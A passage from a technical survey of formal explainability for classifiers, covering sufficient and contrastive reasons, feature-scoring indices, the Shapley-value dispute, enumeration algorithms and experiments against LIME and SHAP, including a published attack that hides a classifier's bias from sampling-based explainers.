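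*Solving Explainability Queries with Quantification* (Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) presents a more general algorithm and tests it on random forests. The algorithm was orders of magnitude faster than solvers for quantified Boolean formulas, the usual tools for logical questions that combine "there is" with "for all".

In *ExplAIner*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) designed a query language in which users can ask for necessary features, relevant features and other kinds of explanation without needing a separate algorithm for each. A fixed number of calls to a SAT solver is enough to answer any given query if one can check in polynomial time whether a set of values guarantees a decision, as one can for decision trees and some kinds of logical circuit.

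### Whether one reason is typical of the others

Audemard and colleagues suggest using the two lists to judge whether a sufficient reason t represents the others well. Any other reason must contain all the necessary features, so the only features of t it can lack are those that aren't necessary. Any features it adds must be relevant features outside t. The number of features that occur in one of the two reasons but not the other is therefore at most

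|t without the necessary features| + |relevant features outside t|.

For the orchid's reason {x1, x4}, the bound is 1 + 2 = 3. The other reason, {x2, x3, x4}, reaches this bound because it lacks x1 and adds x2 and x3.

The bound is the same whichever reason t one starts from. Since t contains every necessary feature and only relevant ones, the sum equals the number of relevant features minus the number of necessary features. Schmidt and colleagues prove the corresponding fact for abduction, that two minimal explanations can differ only on hypotheses that are relevant but not necessary. A low bound therefore shows that all the reasons are similar, but it can't show that one is more typical than another.

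If the bound is zero, the decision has only one sufficient reason. A program can also check this without knowing the relevant features, by testing whether the necessary features guarantee the decision by themselves. If they do, no sufficient reason can contain any other feature. A program can therefore indicate when the reason it displays is the only one.

A high bound is less informative, because the reasons may differ less than the bound allows. The example with four features has three relevant features and no necessary ones, so the bound is 3, but any two of the reasons differ on only two features. The bound can be much too high when reasons are short and many features are relevant, because two reasons of the same length can differ on at most twice the number of non-necessary features in each. The table compares the two limits, using medians from the 2021 experiment.

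| Dataset | Features in one reason | Necessary features | Relevant features | Bound for any two reasons | Limit for two reasons of this length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| compas | 6 | 3 | 16 | 13 | 6 |
| recidivism | 14 | 6 | 60 | 54 | 16 |
| farm-ads | 20 | 16 | 73 | 57 | 8 |

These figures are only illustrations, because the medians in a row may come from different instances. They show that the general bound can be misleading, since it is slightly higher for *farm-ads* than for recidivism even though typical *farm-ads* reasons share most of their features. The limit in the last column is more useful here, but it doesn't apply when the reasons differ in length, as they do in the tree with 127 features.

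Calculating the greatest difference exactly may be much harder. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, in abduction, deciding whether there are two explanations that differ on at least a given number of hypotheses is NP-hard, even when the background knowledge consists only of rules of the form "if x, then y". Their explanations may include unnecessary hypotheses, so the result doesn't directly settle the question for sufficient reasons.

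### What the two lists leave out

Often few features are necessary and many are relevant. In the tree with 127 features, the instance with more than ten trillion reasons has one necessary feature, and all 127 are relevant. Audemard and colleagues give a less extreme example from MNIST, an image with 19,115,685 sufficient reasons, 6 necessary features and 94 relevant ones. The lists of necessary and relevant features are far shorter than the full set of reasons, but they don't show which of the 88 relevant features that are not necessary occur in almost every reason and which occur in only a few.

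The list of relevant features can still be useful because the reader can ignore any feature that is not on it. For the median *adult* instance, this rules out about nine tenths of the binary features that the trees use, but for recidivism only about three fifths.

The lists also don't show which features occur together in a reason. For the orchid with all four features, x1 and x2 are both relevant, but no sufficient reason contains both. Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that deciding whether some reason contains a given set of features is NP-complete, even for decision trees. Each feature in a reason must be the only one from that reason in some clause, so their algorithm tries every clause that could meet this condition for each feature in the given set. The orchid's x2 occurs only in (x1 ∨ x2), which also contains x1, so the two can't belong to the same reason.

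The algorithm takes O(|X||T|^(|Y|+1)) time for a set Y, so it is polynomial for pairs or triples but soon becomes impractical for larger sets. A result about hitting sets in *Efficiently Enumerating Hitting Sets of Hypergraphs Arising in Data Profiling* (2018) implies that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, every algorithm for this problem has a running time whose exponent grows with the size of Y.

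Another question is whether every reason that contains one set of features must also contain a second set. In the loan example, every reason that includes the applicant's age also includes the purpose of the loan. *Transversal Rank, Conformality and Enumeration* (2026) proves that the corresponding question about minimal hitting sets is coNP-complete. The question is equally hard for the sufficient reasons of decision trees, since decision trees can represent any collection of sets.

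## Scoring features by how often they occur in the reasons

The lists of necessary and relevant features don't distinguish a feature that occurs in almost every sufficient reason from one that occurs in only a few. Audemard and colleagues therefore also score each feature by its explanatory importance, which is the share of the instance's sufficient reasons that contain it. If R is the set of these reasons and R(i) is the set of those that contain feature i, the score is |R(i)| / |R|. Necessary features score 1 and irrelevant features score 0. For the orchid with the reasons {x1, x4} and {x2, x3, x4}, x4 scores 1, and x1, x2 and x3 each score 1/2.

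Yu and colleagues introduced the same quantity in 2023 under the name "formal feature attribution".

### Three ways to score a feature

Biradar and colleagues compare three scores. Two come from the theory of voting, where a minimal winning coalition is a group of voters who can pass a motion together but would fail if any of them left. A sufficient reason is the equivalent for features. The third comes from a measure of how strongly a cause contributed to an outcome.

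- The Holler-Packel index counts the reasons that contain the feature: |R(i)|.
- The Deegan-Packel index also counts them, but gives each reason S a weight of 1/|S|, so short reasons count for more. The score is the sum of 1/|S| over all S in R(i).
- The responsibility index is 1/|S| for the smallest reason S that contains the feature, or 0 if there is none.

Dividing the Holler-Packel index by the number of reasons gives explanatory importance, and dividing the Deegan-Packel index by the same number gives what Yu and colleagues call weighted formal feature attribution. The table shows all three indices for the orchid and the loan applicant with the reasons {age, purpose}, {credit} and {balance}.

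| Feature | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, purpose | 1 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Credit, balance | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| x4 | 2 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| x1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x2, x3 | 1 each | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |

The Holler-Packel index gives age and credit the same score, although the applicant's credit is enough for approval by itself and her age is not. The responsibility index gives those two different scores, but it gives x1 and x4 the same score, although only x4 is necessary, because every feature in a shortest reason gets its highest score. The Deegan-Packel index avoids both ties.

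### The axioms behind the indices

Biradar and colleagues justify each index by proving that it is the only one with certain properties. They consider scores that depend only on the sufficient reasons. Below, s(i) and R(i) belong to one decision, and s′(i) and R′(i) to another, possibly by a different classifier.

- Null feature: a feature in no reason scores zero. If R(i) = ∅, then s(i) = 0.
- Symmetry: reordering the features reorders the scores in the same way and changes nothing else.
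- Minimal monotonicity: a feature's score can't fall if it keeps all its reasons and perhaps gains more. If R(i) ⊆ R′(i), then s(i) ≤ s′(i).
- Efficiency: the scores add up to a specified total, C.

If C is the sum of |R(i)| over all features, only the Holler-Packel index satisfies all four. If C is |R|, the number of reasons, only the Deegan-Packel index does. For the orchid, C is 5 in the first case and 2 in the second.

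The two indices therefore differ only in the total. If a decision has a single reason with three features, the three must have equal scores by symmetry. A total of 3 gives each feature 1, and a total of 1 gives each feature 1/3. The axioms don't determine which total is right, and the Holler-Packel total is defined as the sum of the Holler-Packel scores.

The responsibility index keeps the null feature and symmetry axioms and adds three others:

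- Minimum size monotonicity: a feature whose smallest reason is shorter can't score less. If the smallest set in R(i) is at least as large as the smallest in R′(i), then s(i) ≤ s′(i).
- Unit efficiency: if R(i) = {{i}}, then s(i) = 1.
- Contraction: if one merges a set T of relevant features into a single feature, its score is at most the sum of the old scores. The two are equal if T is the smallest reason for each of its features.

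For example, merging the loan applicant's age and purpose into one feature makes that feature a reason by itself. It scores 1, the sum of the original features' scores of 1/2 each.

Biradar and colleagues prove that scores satisfying the first three axioms cannot always add up to 1. If {credit} is the only reason for a decision, credit must score 1. If another decision has two reasons, {credit} and {balance}, minimal monotonicity still requires credit to score at least 1. The same argument applies to balance, so the total is at least 2.

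Explanatory importance also violates minimal monotonicity, because it divides by the number of reasons. If the applicant's balance fell to 40,000, she would lose the reason {balance}, and the explanatory importance of her credit score would rise from 1/3 to 1/2, while the credit score's Holler-Packel index would stay at 1. Explanatory importance ranks the features of any one decision as the Holler-Packel index does, but comparing its values across decisions can be misleading.

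### Different reasons with the same scores

Suppose one classifier returns 1 if a and b are both 1, or if c and d are both 1. A second returns 1 if a and c are both 1, or if b and d are both 1. When all four features are 1, the sufficient reasons are {a, b} and {c, d} for the first classifier and {a, c} and {b, d} for the second. Neither decision has a necessary feature, and all four features are relevant to both. In each case, every feature has a Holler-Packel index of 1, and its explanatory importance, Deegan-Packel index and responsibility index are all 1/2.

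However, the same change can affect the decisions differently. If a and b both become 0, the first classifier still returns 1 because of c and d, but the second returns 0.

No other symmetric score that depends only on the reasons can distinguish these decisions. The first decision's four features must all have the same score, because swapping a with b, or the pair {a, b} with {c, d}, doesn't change the set of reasons. Swapping b and c turns these reasons into the second decision's, so its features must have that same score too. Such scores therefore can't show which features work together.

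### Counting reasons without listing them

Listing all the reasons of the median lending loan instance would take years, but a program can count them in about a second. Audemard and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Start from the reduced clauses, which are the decision's contrastive explanations. Write a new formula with one variable per feature, which is true if the feature belongs to the reason. Each way of satisfying the formula must correspond to exactly one sufficient reason.
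2. Convert this formula into clauses. The conversion adds auxiliary variables, but the original variables determine their values, so the number of solutions stays the same.
3. Use a program called D4 to compile the clauses into a circuit in which the parts of an "and" share no variables and the options of an "or" can't both be true.
4. Count the solutions by multiplying at each "and" and adding at each "or", with an adjustment for variables that only some options mention. To find how many reasons contain a feature, fix its variable to true and count again.

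For a tree, the formula in the first step needs only two kinds of condition. Every clause must contain a selected feature, which makes the selection a hitting set. Every selected feature must also be the only selected one in at least one clause, which makes the hitting set minimal.

The orchid's clauses are (x1 ∨ x2), (x1 ∨ x3) and x4, so every solution must select x4. If it also selects x1, it can't select x2 or x3, since neither would be the only selected variable in a clause. If it doesn't select x1, it must select both x2 and x3. One of these two solutions contains x1, so the explanatory importance of x1 is 1/2.

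The comb-shaped tree with 21 features shows why this can be much faster than listing the reasons. Its ten pairs of spine and side features share no clause, so the program can treat each pair separately. Each pair contributes two options, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 reasons. Fixing one feature of a pair leaves 512 of them, so every feature except the last has an explanatory importance of 1/2.

In the 2021 experiment, the median time to compute both the count and every feature's explanatory importance was still at most one second, except on the three datasets where some instances timed out.

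Audemard and colleagues also turn the scores into a heat map for the MNIST image with 19,115,685 sufficient reasons. Blue marks pixels that are on and red marks pixels that are off, with a stronger colour for greater explanatory importance. A second map beside it shows the 6 necessary and 94 relevant features. It gives all 88 features that are relevant but not necessary the same shade, whereas the heat map shows which of them occur in many reasons.

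Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that this speed can't be guaranteed. Counting the reasons that contain a given feature is #P-complete even for decision trees, which means it is as hard as any problem in #P. They start from the problem of counting a graph's minimal vertex covers, which are minimal sets of nodes that touch every edge. They add two new nodes to the graph, v and w, joined by an edge. Each minimal cover of the original graph can be extended with either v or w, so the number of covers that contain v equals the number of original covers. A decision tree of polynomial size can have the enlarged graph's minimal covers as its sufficient reasons.

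In that construction, v always has an explanatory importance of exactly 1/2, so the proof shows only that the count is hard to compute. The share is no easier to compute, however. Given any tree with N sufficient reasons for a positive instance, we can add a new root, y, that leads to this tree if y is 0 and to a single new test, t, if y is 1. If both new features are 1 in the instance and t = 1 gives a positive result, the sufficient reasons are {y, t} and each of the N old reasons with t added. The explanatory importance of y is therefore 1/(N + 1), so computing it exactly also gives N.

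The theorem and the experiment are consistent. The theorem concerns the worst case, in which the compiled circuit can be exponentially larger than the tree. The instances that timed out show that some trees learned from real data are also too difficult for this method.

### A test against LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP are widely used programs that score features without analysing a classifier's structure. LIME creates variations of an instance, observes the classifier's outputs and fits a simple model to them. SHAP estimates how much each feature contributes on average as more feature values become known. Both programs feed the classifier artificial inputs, many of which don't resemble real data.

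In 2020, Slack and colleagues published a way to exploit this. Their classifier first predicts whether an input is real or artificial. It applies a biased model, which uses only a sensitive feature such as race, to inputs that seem real, and a harmless model, which uses other features, to the rest. Because LIME and SHAP test the classifier mostly on artificial inputs, their explanations mainly reflect the harmless model.

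Biradar and colleagues tested their indices on such classifiers, using risk scores for 6,172 defendants from the Compas dataset and credit data for 1,000 loan applicants. The sensitive feature was race in the Compas data and gender in the credit data. For Compas, the harmless model used two artificial features unrelated to race. The researchers listed all the sufficient reasons with MARCO, the general-purpose enumeration algorithm, and ranked the features by each index. The table shows how often the sensitive feature came first, including ties.

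| Classifier built to fool | Data | The program it targets | Responsibility | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Compas | 0% | 92.1% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| SHAP | Compas | 41.6% | 94.6% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| LIME | German credit | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For the fourth combination, the article reports that SHAP never ranked gender first, while the indices ranked it first for at least about 87% of instances. Where the indices didn't rank race first, the classifier had misclassified a real person as an artificial input and had actually used the harmless features.

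Responsibility has the highest figures for Compas partly because it produces more ties. In the test against LIME, it also ranked each harmless feature first for 60.1% of instances, compared with 15.7% for Holler-Packel.

The indices did well because they used reasons computed from the whole classifier, so the attack could not hide the classifier's behaviour on real people. This is strong evidence for exact reasons over sampling when someone is trying to deceive the user, but weak evidence about which formula best summarises those reasons. Also, the attack was designed to fool LIME and SHAP, and the experiment didn't include one designed to fool the indices.

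The lender that refuses anyone who has no savings and is either new in their job or foreign-born could carry out such an attack. For an applicant who meets all three conditions, being foreign-born has an explanatory importance of 1/2. If the lender replaces "new in their job" with nine separate employment conditions, any of which is enough for refusal when the applicant has no savings, an applicant who meets every condition has ten reasons for refusal. Being foreign-born now scores only 1/10, although the lender treats foreign-born applicants with good employment records no better than before.

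### Whether frequency measures importance

*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) calls formal feature attribution an "unbiased" measure of influence. The measure treats every reason equally, but the number of reasons that contain a feature depends heavily on how many ways the other features can be combined.

In Cooper and Amgoud's example with 21 features, the classifier uses only the last one. If one excludes impossible instances without comparing coverage, there are 184,757 reasons: the last feature alone, and every set of ten of the other 20. The last feature appears in only one reason, so its explanatory importance is 1/184,757, while each of the others scores almost exactly 1/2.

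The Deegan-Packel index doesn't solve the problem. It gives the last feature a score of 1 and each of the others about 9,238, because they each appear in 92,378 reasons and dividing by ten does little to offset that. The responsibility index ranks the last feature first, giving it 1 and the others 1/10 each.

Frequency can also give surprising results when the features are independent. In the tree with 127 features and more than ten trillion reasons, the root feature occurs in both of the shortest reasons. But it occurs in only one of every 3,263,443 reasons overall, which gives it the lowest explanatory importance of any feature in the tree.

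Audemard and colleagues define the same score for contrastive explanations, and a program can compute this version for a tree in polynomial time. The root of the 127-feature tree scores highest, occurring in 32 of the 64 contrastive explanations. The instance's only necessary feature occurs in just one and ties for the lowest score. For the orchid, x1 occurs in two of the three contrastive explanations, and the necessary feature x4 in only one. A necessary feature can score low because it can change the decision by itself, so it doesn't need to occur in many combinations.

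Audemard and colleagues warn against confusing explanatory importance with ordinary feature importance. Their score applies to one instance rather than the whole classifier, and it concerns explaining a decision rather than predicting it. The score measures precisely how often a feature occurs in the reasons, but whether this makes the feature important depends on what the reader wants to know.

### The dispute over Shapley values

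SHAP is based on Shapley values, a method from the 1950s for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among the players of a game. Here the players are features, and a function v gives the value of each set of features. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is the sum, over all sets S that don't contain i, of

|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)).

The Shapley value of feature i is the average amount that i adds to the value v(S) of a feature set S when features join the set one at a time in random order. In SHAP, v(S) is the classifier's average output when the features in S keep the instance's values and the others vary. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), Shapley values are the only attribution method with four desirable properties, including that the scores add up to a specified total and that an uninformative feature scores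 zero.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example in which the scores are misleading. A model has two yes-or-no features, x1 and x2, and returns 1 whenever x1 = 1. If x1 = 0, it returns 3/2 when x2 = 1 and −1/2 when x2 = 0. In the instance being explained, both features are 1, and all inputs are assumed to be equally likely.

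| Features fixed | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 3/4 |
| x1 | 1 |
| x2 | 5/4 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 |

If x1 joins first, it raises the average by 1/4, and if it joins second, it lowers the average by 1/4, so its Shapley value is 0. The feature x2 adds 1/2 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its value is 1/4. But {x1} is the only sufficient reason, and x1 is the only feature that can change the output when changed alone.

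Such cases also occur outside invented models. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) examined two decision trees from earlier publications, one for medical diagnosis. At least one irrelevant feature had a larger absolute Shapley value than some relevant feature for 19.7% of the instances of the first tree and 16.8% of those of the second. For five decision diagrams built from public datasets, the figure ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%.

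For one patient, the sufficient reasons are {age, zone} and {age, vomiting}, where the zone is rural, peri-urban or urban. The absence of petechiae (small spots on the skin) is irrelevant because it appears in neither reason. Yet its Shapley value of −0.1428 is larger in magnitude than those of zone and vomiting, which are 0.0449 each.

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the values measure something different. The patient's lack of petechiae lowers the average output over many possible patients, even if his age and zone determine his own diagnosis. Huang and Marques-Silva respond that irrelevant features are never needed to keep a prediction or to change it, so giving them importance misleads people who rely on the scores. This argument is strongest for relevant features that score zero, like x1 in the small example. It is weaker for irrelevant features with nonzero scores, like x2,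 because x2 does affect the output once x1 has changed.

Another reply is that the result depends on the choice of v. *Null importance* (2026) shows that some versions of v give credit to a feature that only repeats information from another, whereas a causal version gives zero to any feature without a causal effect. Similarly, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* states that when features depend on each other, only the version that varies them independently guarantees a score of zero for features the model doesn't use.

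But these corrections don't remove the problem in the small example, because its features are already independent and the model does use x2 when x1 is 0.

A feature can be irrelevant to one decision but matter to others, like petechiae in the medical tree. For the median *adult* instance in the 2021 experiment, about nine tenths of the trees' binary features were irrelevant to the decision. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) argues that truly irrelevant features are rare outside contrived examples, because most learned models use every available feature to some degree. That may be right about features a model never uses, but it doesn't cover features that are irrelevant only to some decisions.

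Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP that cites its "demonstrated effectiveness", its contribution to discoveries published in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. They answer that popularity can't establish rigour and that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. However, their counterexamples don't show how many of those conclusions are wrong.

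The critics have changed their position. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". *The Explanation Game* (2025) blamed the choice of v rather than Shapley values as such. Létoffé and colleagues describe a replacement that sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the decision and to 0 otherwise. With this v, a feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

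With this choice, the loan applicant's credit score and balance each receive 5/12, and her age and purpose each receive 1/12. For the orchid, x4 receives 7/12, x1 receives 1/4, and x2 and x3 each receive 1/12. Like the Deegan-Packel index, the new scores avoid both earlier ties.

They also do much better than frequency on the example with 21 features. If the features join in random order, the last feature is decisive whenever fewer than ten others come before it. This happens with probability 10/21, so the last feature scores about 0.48 and each of the others about 0.026. The number of possible combinations matters less here because only one feature can be decisive in each order. But the new scores are symmetric and depend only on the reasons, so they can't distinguish {a, b} and {c, d} from {a, c} and {b, d} either.

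Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with nuSHAP, a program that approximates the new scores, on 11 datasets and five types of classifier. They measured how similar the rankings of the top five features were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average similarity was 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 for *adult* and 0.00 for MNIST. These results show that the choice of v can matter greatly in practice. They don't show that nuSHAP's rankings are more useful, since the researchers used those rankings as the standard.

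The test ran both programs on the same samples of inputs, so a set of features counted as sufficient if it guaranteed the decision within the sample. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the new scores exactly, even for classifiers where one can quickly check whether a set of features guarantees the decision.

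## Estimating the scores from a partial list of reasons

The program that counts a decision tree's sufficient reasons starts from the complete set of contrastive explanations. That set is easy to compute for a tree but not for most other classifiers, and even for trees the counting sometimes takes too long. Yu and colleagues (2023) therefore estimate explanatory importance from the reasons a program can find in the time available. A feature's estimated score is the share of those reasons that contain it.

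### The enumeration algorithm

The algorithm is adapted from MARCO, which researchers originally designed to find the minimal contradictory parts of a logical formula. It keeps one list of sufficient reasons and one of contrastive explanations, both empty at first, and repeats these steps:

1. Propose a minimal hitting set of the sufficient reasons found so far, other than those already listed as contrastive explanations. If there is none, stop.
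2. Test whether the decision can change when the proposed features are free to vary and all others keep their values.
3. If it can, add the proposal to the list of contrastive explanations.
4. If it can't, the other features guarantee the decision. Run the deletion algorithm on them and add the result to the list of sufficient reasons.

Here is a run for the orchid with all four features, with deletions in the order x1 to x4.

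| Round | Proposal | Can the decision change? | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no features | no | sufficient reason {x2, x3, x4} |
| 2 | {x2} | no, the orchid is still fragrant and sympodial | sufficient reason {x1, x4} |
| 3 | {x4} | yes | contrastive explanation {x4} |
| 4 | {x1, x2} | yes | contrastive explanation {x1, x2} |
| 5 | {x1, x3} | yes | contrastive explanation {x1, x3} |
| 6 | none left | | stop |

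The first proposal is empty because there are no reasons to hit yet. In the second round, the algorithm could also have proposed {x3} or {x4}.

No round repeats an earlier result. A new sufficient reason contains none of the proposed features, while every reason already on the list contains at least one. A successful proposal has no unnecessary features. If any one were removed, the rest would share no feature with some reason on the list, and that reason would still guarantee the decision.

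When no proposals remain, both lists are complete. Suppose a sufficient reason were still missing. It can't contain any listed reason, so each listed reason has a feature outside the missing one. Those outside features include a minimal hitting set of the listed reasons. Changing the features in this set can't alter the decision, because the missing reason still holds, so the set can't be on the list of contrastive explanations. The algorithm would therefore still have a proposal to test.

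### Stopping early

Every reason on the list is a sufficient reason, so the algorithm can stop at any time and still give usable results, which makes it an "anytime algorithm". The counting program, by contrast, gives no scores until it has compiled the whole formula.

If the run above stopped after the first round, x2, x3 and x4 would each have an estimated score of 1 and x1 a score of 0. The true scores are 1 for x4 and 1/2 for the others, so the errors add up to 1.5. After the second round the estimates are exact, but the algorithm needs four more rounds to establish that there are no other reasons.

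Even from a short list, we can be certain that any feature in a listed reason is relevant and that any feature missing from at least one listed reason is not necessary. A contrastive explanation with only one feature proves that this feature is necessary. But an estimated score of 0 doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant, and a score of 1 doesn't prove that it is necessary. After the first round, x1 scores 0 although it is relevant, and x2 scores 1 although it isn't necessary.

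### Why search for contrastive explanations

The algorithm also works with the two kinds of explanation swapped, as in the program by Ignatiev and colleagues that proposes sufficient reasons. Yu and colleagues use the first version and collect sufficient reasons as a by-product, although the swapped version seems the obvious choice for someone who wants those reasons.

Most early proposals fail because the algorithm hasn't yet identified which features matter. Each failure produces an explanation of the other kind, so a search for contrastive explanations finds many sufficient reasons early on.

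The swapped version starts slowly, particularly when reasons are long. A minimal hitting set of k sets has at most k features, because each feature must hit some set that no other feature in the hitting set hits. A program that searches for sufficient reasons therefore can't propose one with 16 features until it has found at least 16 contrastive explanations.

The reasons found as by-products also tend to be more varied. Each new reason must leave out at least one feature of every earlier one. Programs that list hitting sets often propose sets that differ only slightly from the previous one, so a direct search for sufficient reasons can produce many similar ones in a row.

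The direct search can produce a complete list much faster. Both versions record every explanation of both kinds once, so they need the same number of rounds, but not the same number of tests. Recording a successful proposal takes one test, while the deletion algorithm needs a test for each feature it tries to remove. If a decision has far more sufficient reasons than contrastive explanations, proposing the reasons takes fewer tests than extracting each one by deletion.

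### Switching between the two searches

Yu, Farr and colleagues (2024), in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution*, combine the advantages of both versions. Their program starts by searching for contrastive explanations and later switches to searching for sufficient reasons, without losing anything it has found. It switches when either of these conditions holds:

- The last 50 sufficient reasons are on average at least twice as long as the last 50 contrastive explanations. Extracting such long reasons by deletion is expensive.
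- The length of a new contrastive explanation is within one feature of the average for the last 50. The researchers take this as a sign that the reasons found so far are varied enough.

They tested the program on boosted trees, with 15 instances from each of five datasets. Three datasets contained images reduced to 10×10 pixels, and the other two contained news headlines (*Sarcasm*) and tweets (*Disaster*). The table shows the average number of explanations and the average time to list them all.

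| Dataset | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations | Search for reasons (seconds) | Search for contrastive explanations (seconds) | Switch (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 vs 3 | 15,781 | 17,158 | 9,351 | 14,787 | 9,971 |
| Digits 1 vs 7 | 4,028 | 3,559 | 2,844 | 7,412 | 2,959 |
| Chest X-rays | 8,803 | 6,149 | 1,972 | 8,344 | 2,016 |
| *Disaster* | 22,853 | 4,792 | 1,439 | 32,625 | 1,626 |
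| *Sarcasm* | 12,542 | 488 | 670 | 33,391 | 975 |

These times fit the argument about computing time. Searching for reasons directly has a greater speed advantage on datasets with more sufficient reasons per contrastive explanation. The direct search was 1.6 times as fast for digits 1 vs 3 and 50 times as fast for *Sarcasm*.

Early in the run, searching for contrastive explanations gave better estimates on average than the direct search, which overtook it after about 2% of the time that the slowest method needed. The combined program switched from the contrastive search to the direct one after 107 seconds on average. It took 3,510 seconds to finish, compared with 3,255 for the direct search and 19,312 for the contrastive search. It therefore gave better early estimates than the direct search but took about 8% longer overall. But on *Sarcasm*, the direct search ranked the features better from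 the start, so beginning with the contrastive search did not help.

The scores can also be calculated from the full set of contrastive explanations, without listing the reasons. In the same article, Yu and colleagues prove that this calculation is #P-hard, even if every contrastive explanation has only two features. They miscount some of the hitting sets in their proof, but a simpler argument gives the same result.

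The argument resembles the one for decision trees. If we add a new feature and pair it with every old one, its score is N/(N + 1), where N is the number of minimal hitting sets of the original pairs. Computing the score is therefore as hard as counting those sets.

### How close the estimates came

In 2023, Yu and colleagues tested the original method on boosted trees with 25 trees of depth 3 per class. For 11 tabular datasets, they could list every reason and compute the exact scores. They measured the error of LIME and SHAP by adding up the absolute differences from these scores over all features. The average error per dataset ranged from 1.39 to 5.13 for LIME and from 1.40 to 4.76 for SHAP. For *adult*, which has 12 features here, SHAP's error was 4.47.

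The researchers also compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. LIME scored between −0.36 and 0.22, and SHAP between −0.39 and 0.27.

They tested the estimates on images, using 15 from each dataset. The errors below are again sums over all pixels.

| Images | LIME | SHAP | Estimate after 10 seconds | Estimate after 1,200 seconds |
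|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10, digits 1 vs 3 | 11.50 | 10.07 | 5.74 | 2.67 |
| 10×10, digits 1 vs 7 | 12.64 | 8.28 | 4.16 | 1.01 |
| 10×10, chest X-rays | 17.32 | 17.90 | 5.37 | 1.64 |
| 28×28, digits 1 vs 3 | 49.66 | 22.77 | 9.44 | 3.13 |
| 28×28, digits 1 vs 7 | 55.10 | 24.92 | 11.78 | 3.30 |
| 28×28, chest X-rays | 62.94 | 31.55 | 8.17 | 3.77 |

For the small images of 1 and 7, the estimate was off by an average of about 0.04 per pixel after 10 seconds and 0.01 after 20 minutes. LIME and SHAP took less than a second per image.

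The rankings improved more slowly. After 10 seconds, the estimate had a Kendall's tau of 0.52 for these images, only slightly better than SHAP's 0.47. For the small images of 1 and 3, the estimate had 0.49 and SHAP had 0.48. After 20 minutes, the estimate reached 0.89 for the first set of images and 0.80 for the small ones.

The exact scores for the full-size images were unknown, so the researchers used the result of a two-hour run of their own method as the reference. The errors in the last three rows therefore measure how much the estimates changed between the given time and two hours. If the two-hour list overrepresented some features, the earlier lists could share that bias and still appear accurate.

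### What the error says about LIME and SHAP

Yu and colleagues call the attributions of LIME and SHAP "quite erroneous", but they measure error only as distance from explanatory importance. Their own method estimates explanatory importance and becomes exact if it runs to the end, while LIME and SHAP were designed to compute something else. The comparison counts against LIME and SHAP only if explanatory importance is the right measure, a condition stated in the article's conclusion.

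The choice of standard could change which method is most accurate. Even a perfect calculation of explanatory importance would have an error of 2/3 for the loan applicant if measured against the alternative Shapley values described by Létoffé and colleagues, because it scores all four of her features equally.

The way Yu and colleagues converted the scores may also have put LIME and SHAP at a disadvantage. Both programs give negative scores to features that count against the decision, but explanatory importance is never negative, so the researchers took absolute values and scaled them to between 0 and 1.

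Converting the scores to absolute values can make an irrelevant feature look important. Suppose a classifier adds up points for each feature, and one feature has the value least favourable to the decision. No sufficient reason contains this feature, because changing it could only make the decision more secure. SHAP can give it a large negative score, which the conversion turns into a large positive one. Replacing negative scores with zero would have avoided the error in this case. The comparison of rankings also used absolute values, so it has the same problem.

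None of this affects the finding that the estimates approach explanatory importance on the small images. The estimates are a practical way to compute that score for a boosted tree, whether or not it is the best score to show people.

### Why a partial list is not a random sample

If a program could draw 1,000 sufficient reasons at random, each estimated score would be within about 0.03 of the true one 95% of the time. This margin doesn't apply to the algorithm's list, because earlier results and the order of deletion determine which reason comes next.

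The comb-shaped tree with 21 features shows how large the bias can be. Every paired spine or side feature has a true score of 1/2. Suppose the algorithm always proposes the smallest set available and the deletion algorithm always tries to remove spine features first.

The first reason the algorithm finds then contains all ten side features. The next ten reasons each replace one side feature with its spine feature, and the following 45 each replace two. After these 56 reasons, the estimated score is 0.18 for every paired spine feature and 0.82 for every side feature. With 56 randomly chosen reasons, the estimates would usually be within about 0.13 of 1/2. After 638 of the 1,024 reasons, the algorithm's estimates are still 0.40 and 0.60.

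Using a random order for each deletion would reduce this bias, but it wouldn't make the list a random sample. The example is artificial, and the average errors in the 2023 experiments fell steadily as the program ran. But a user who stops early doesn't know how far off the scores for an individual decision might be. Yu and colleagues leave open whether the estimates converge quickly in general.

### Recent uses and improvements

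*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* uses the same algorithm to explain finite automata, which read a word one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it. The features are the positions in the word. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of positions whose symbols guarantee the result, whatever symbols fill the other positions.

The article adds a faster way to start the search for sufficient reasons. The program first changes one position at a time to find every contrastive explanation that consists of a single position, then starts the search with these already on its list. This made a large difference for an automaton with 30,590 states that combined 98 patterns of suspicious network traffic, but it didn't help with automata that check paths through mazes.

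Among the runs that finished within ten minutes, the search for contrastive explanations took 24.0 seconds on average and the search for sufficient reasons took 21.6, or 19.4 with the faster start. But the search for contrastive explanations did better on the hardest problems. The words averaged 50 sufficient reasons and 255 contrastive explanations, the reverse of the pattern in the *Sarcasm* data, so the argument about computation now favours proposing contrastive explanations.

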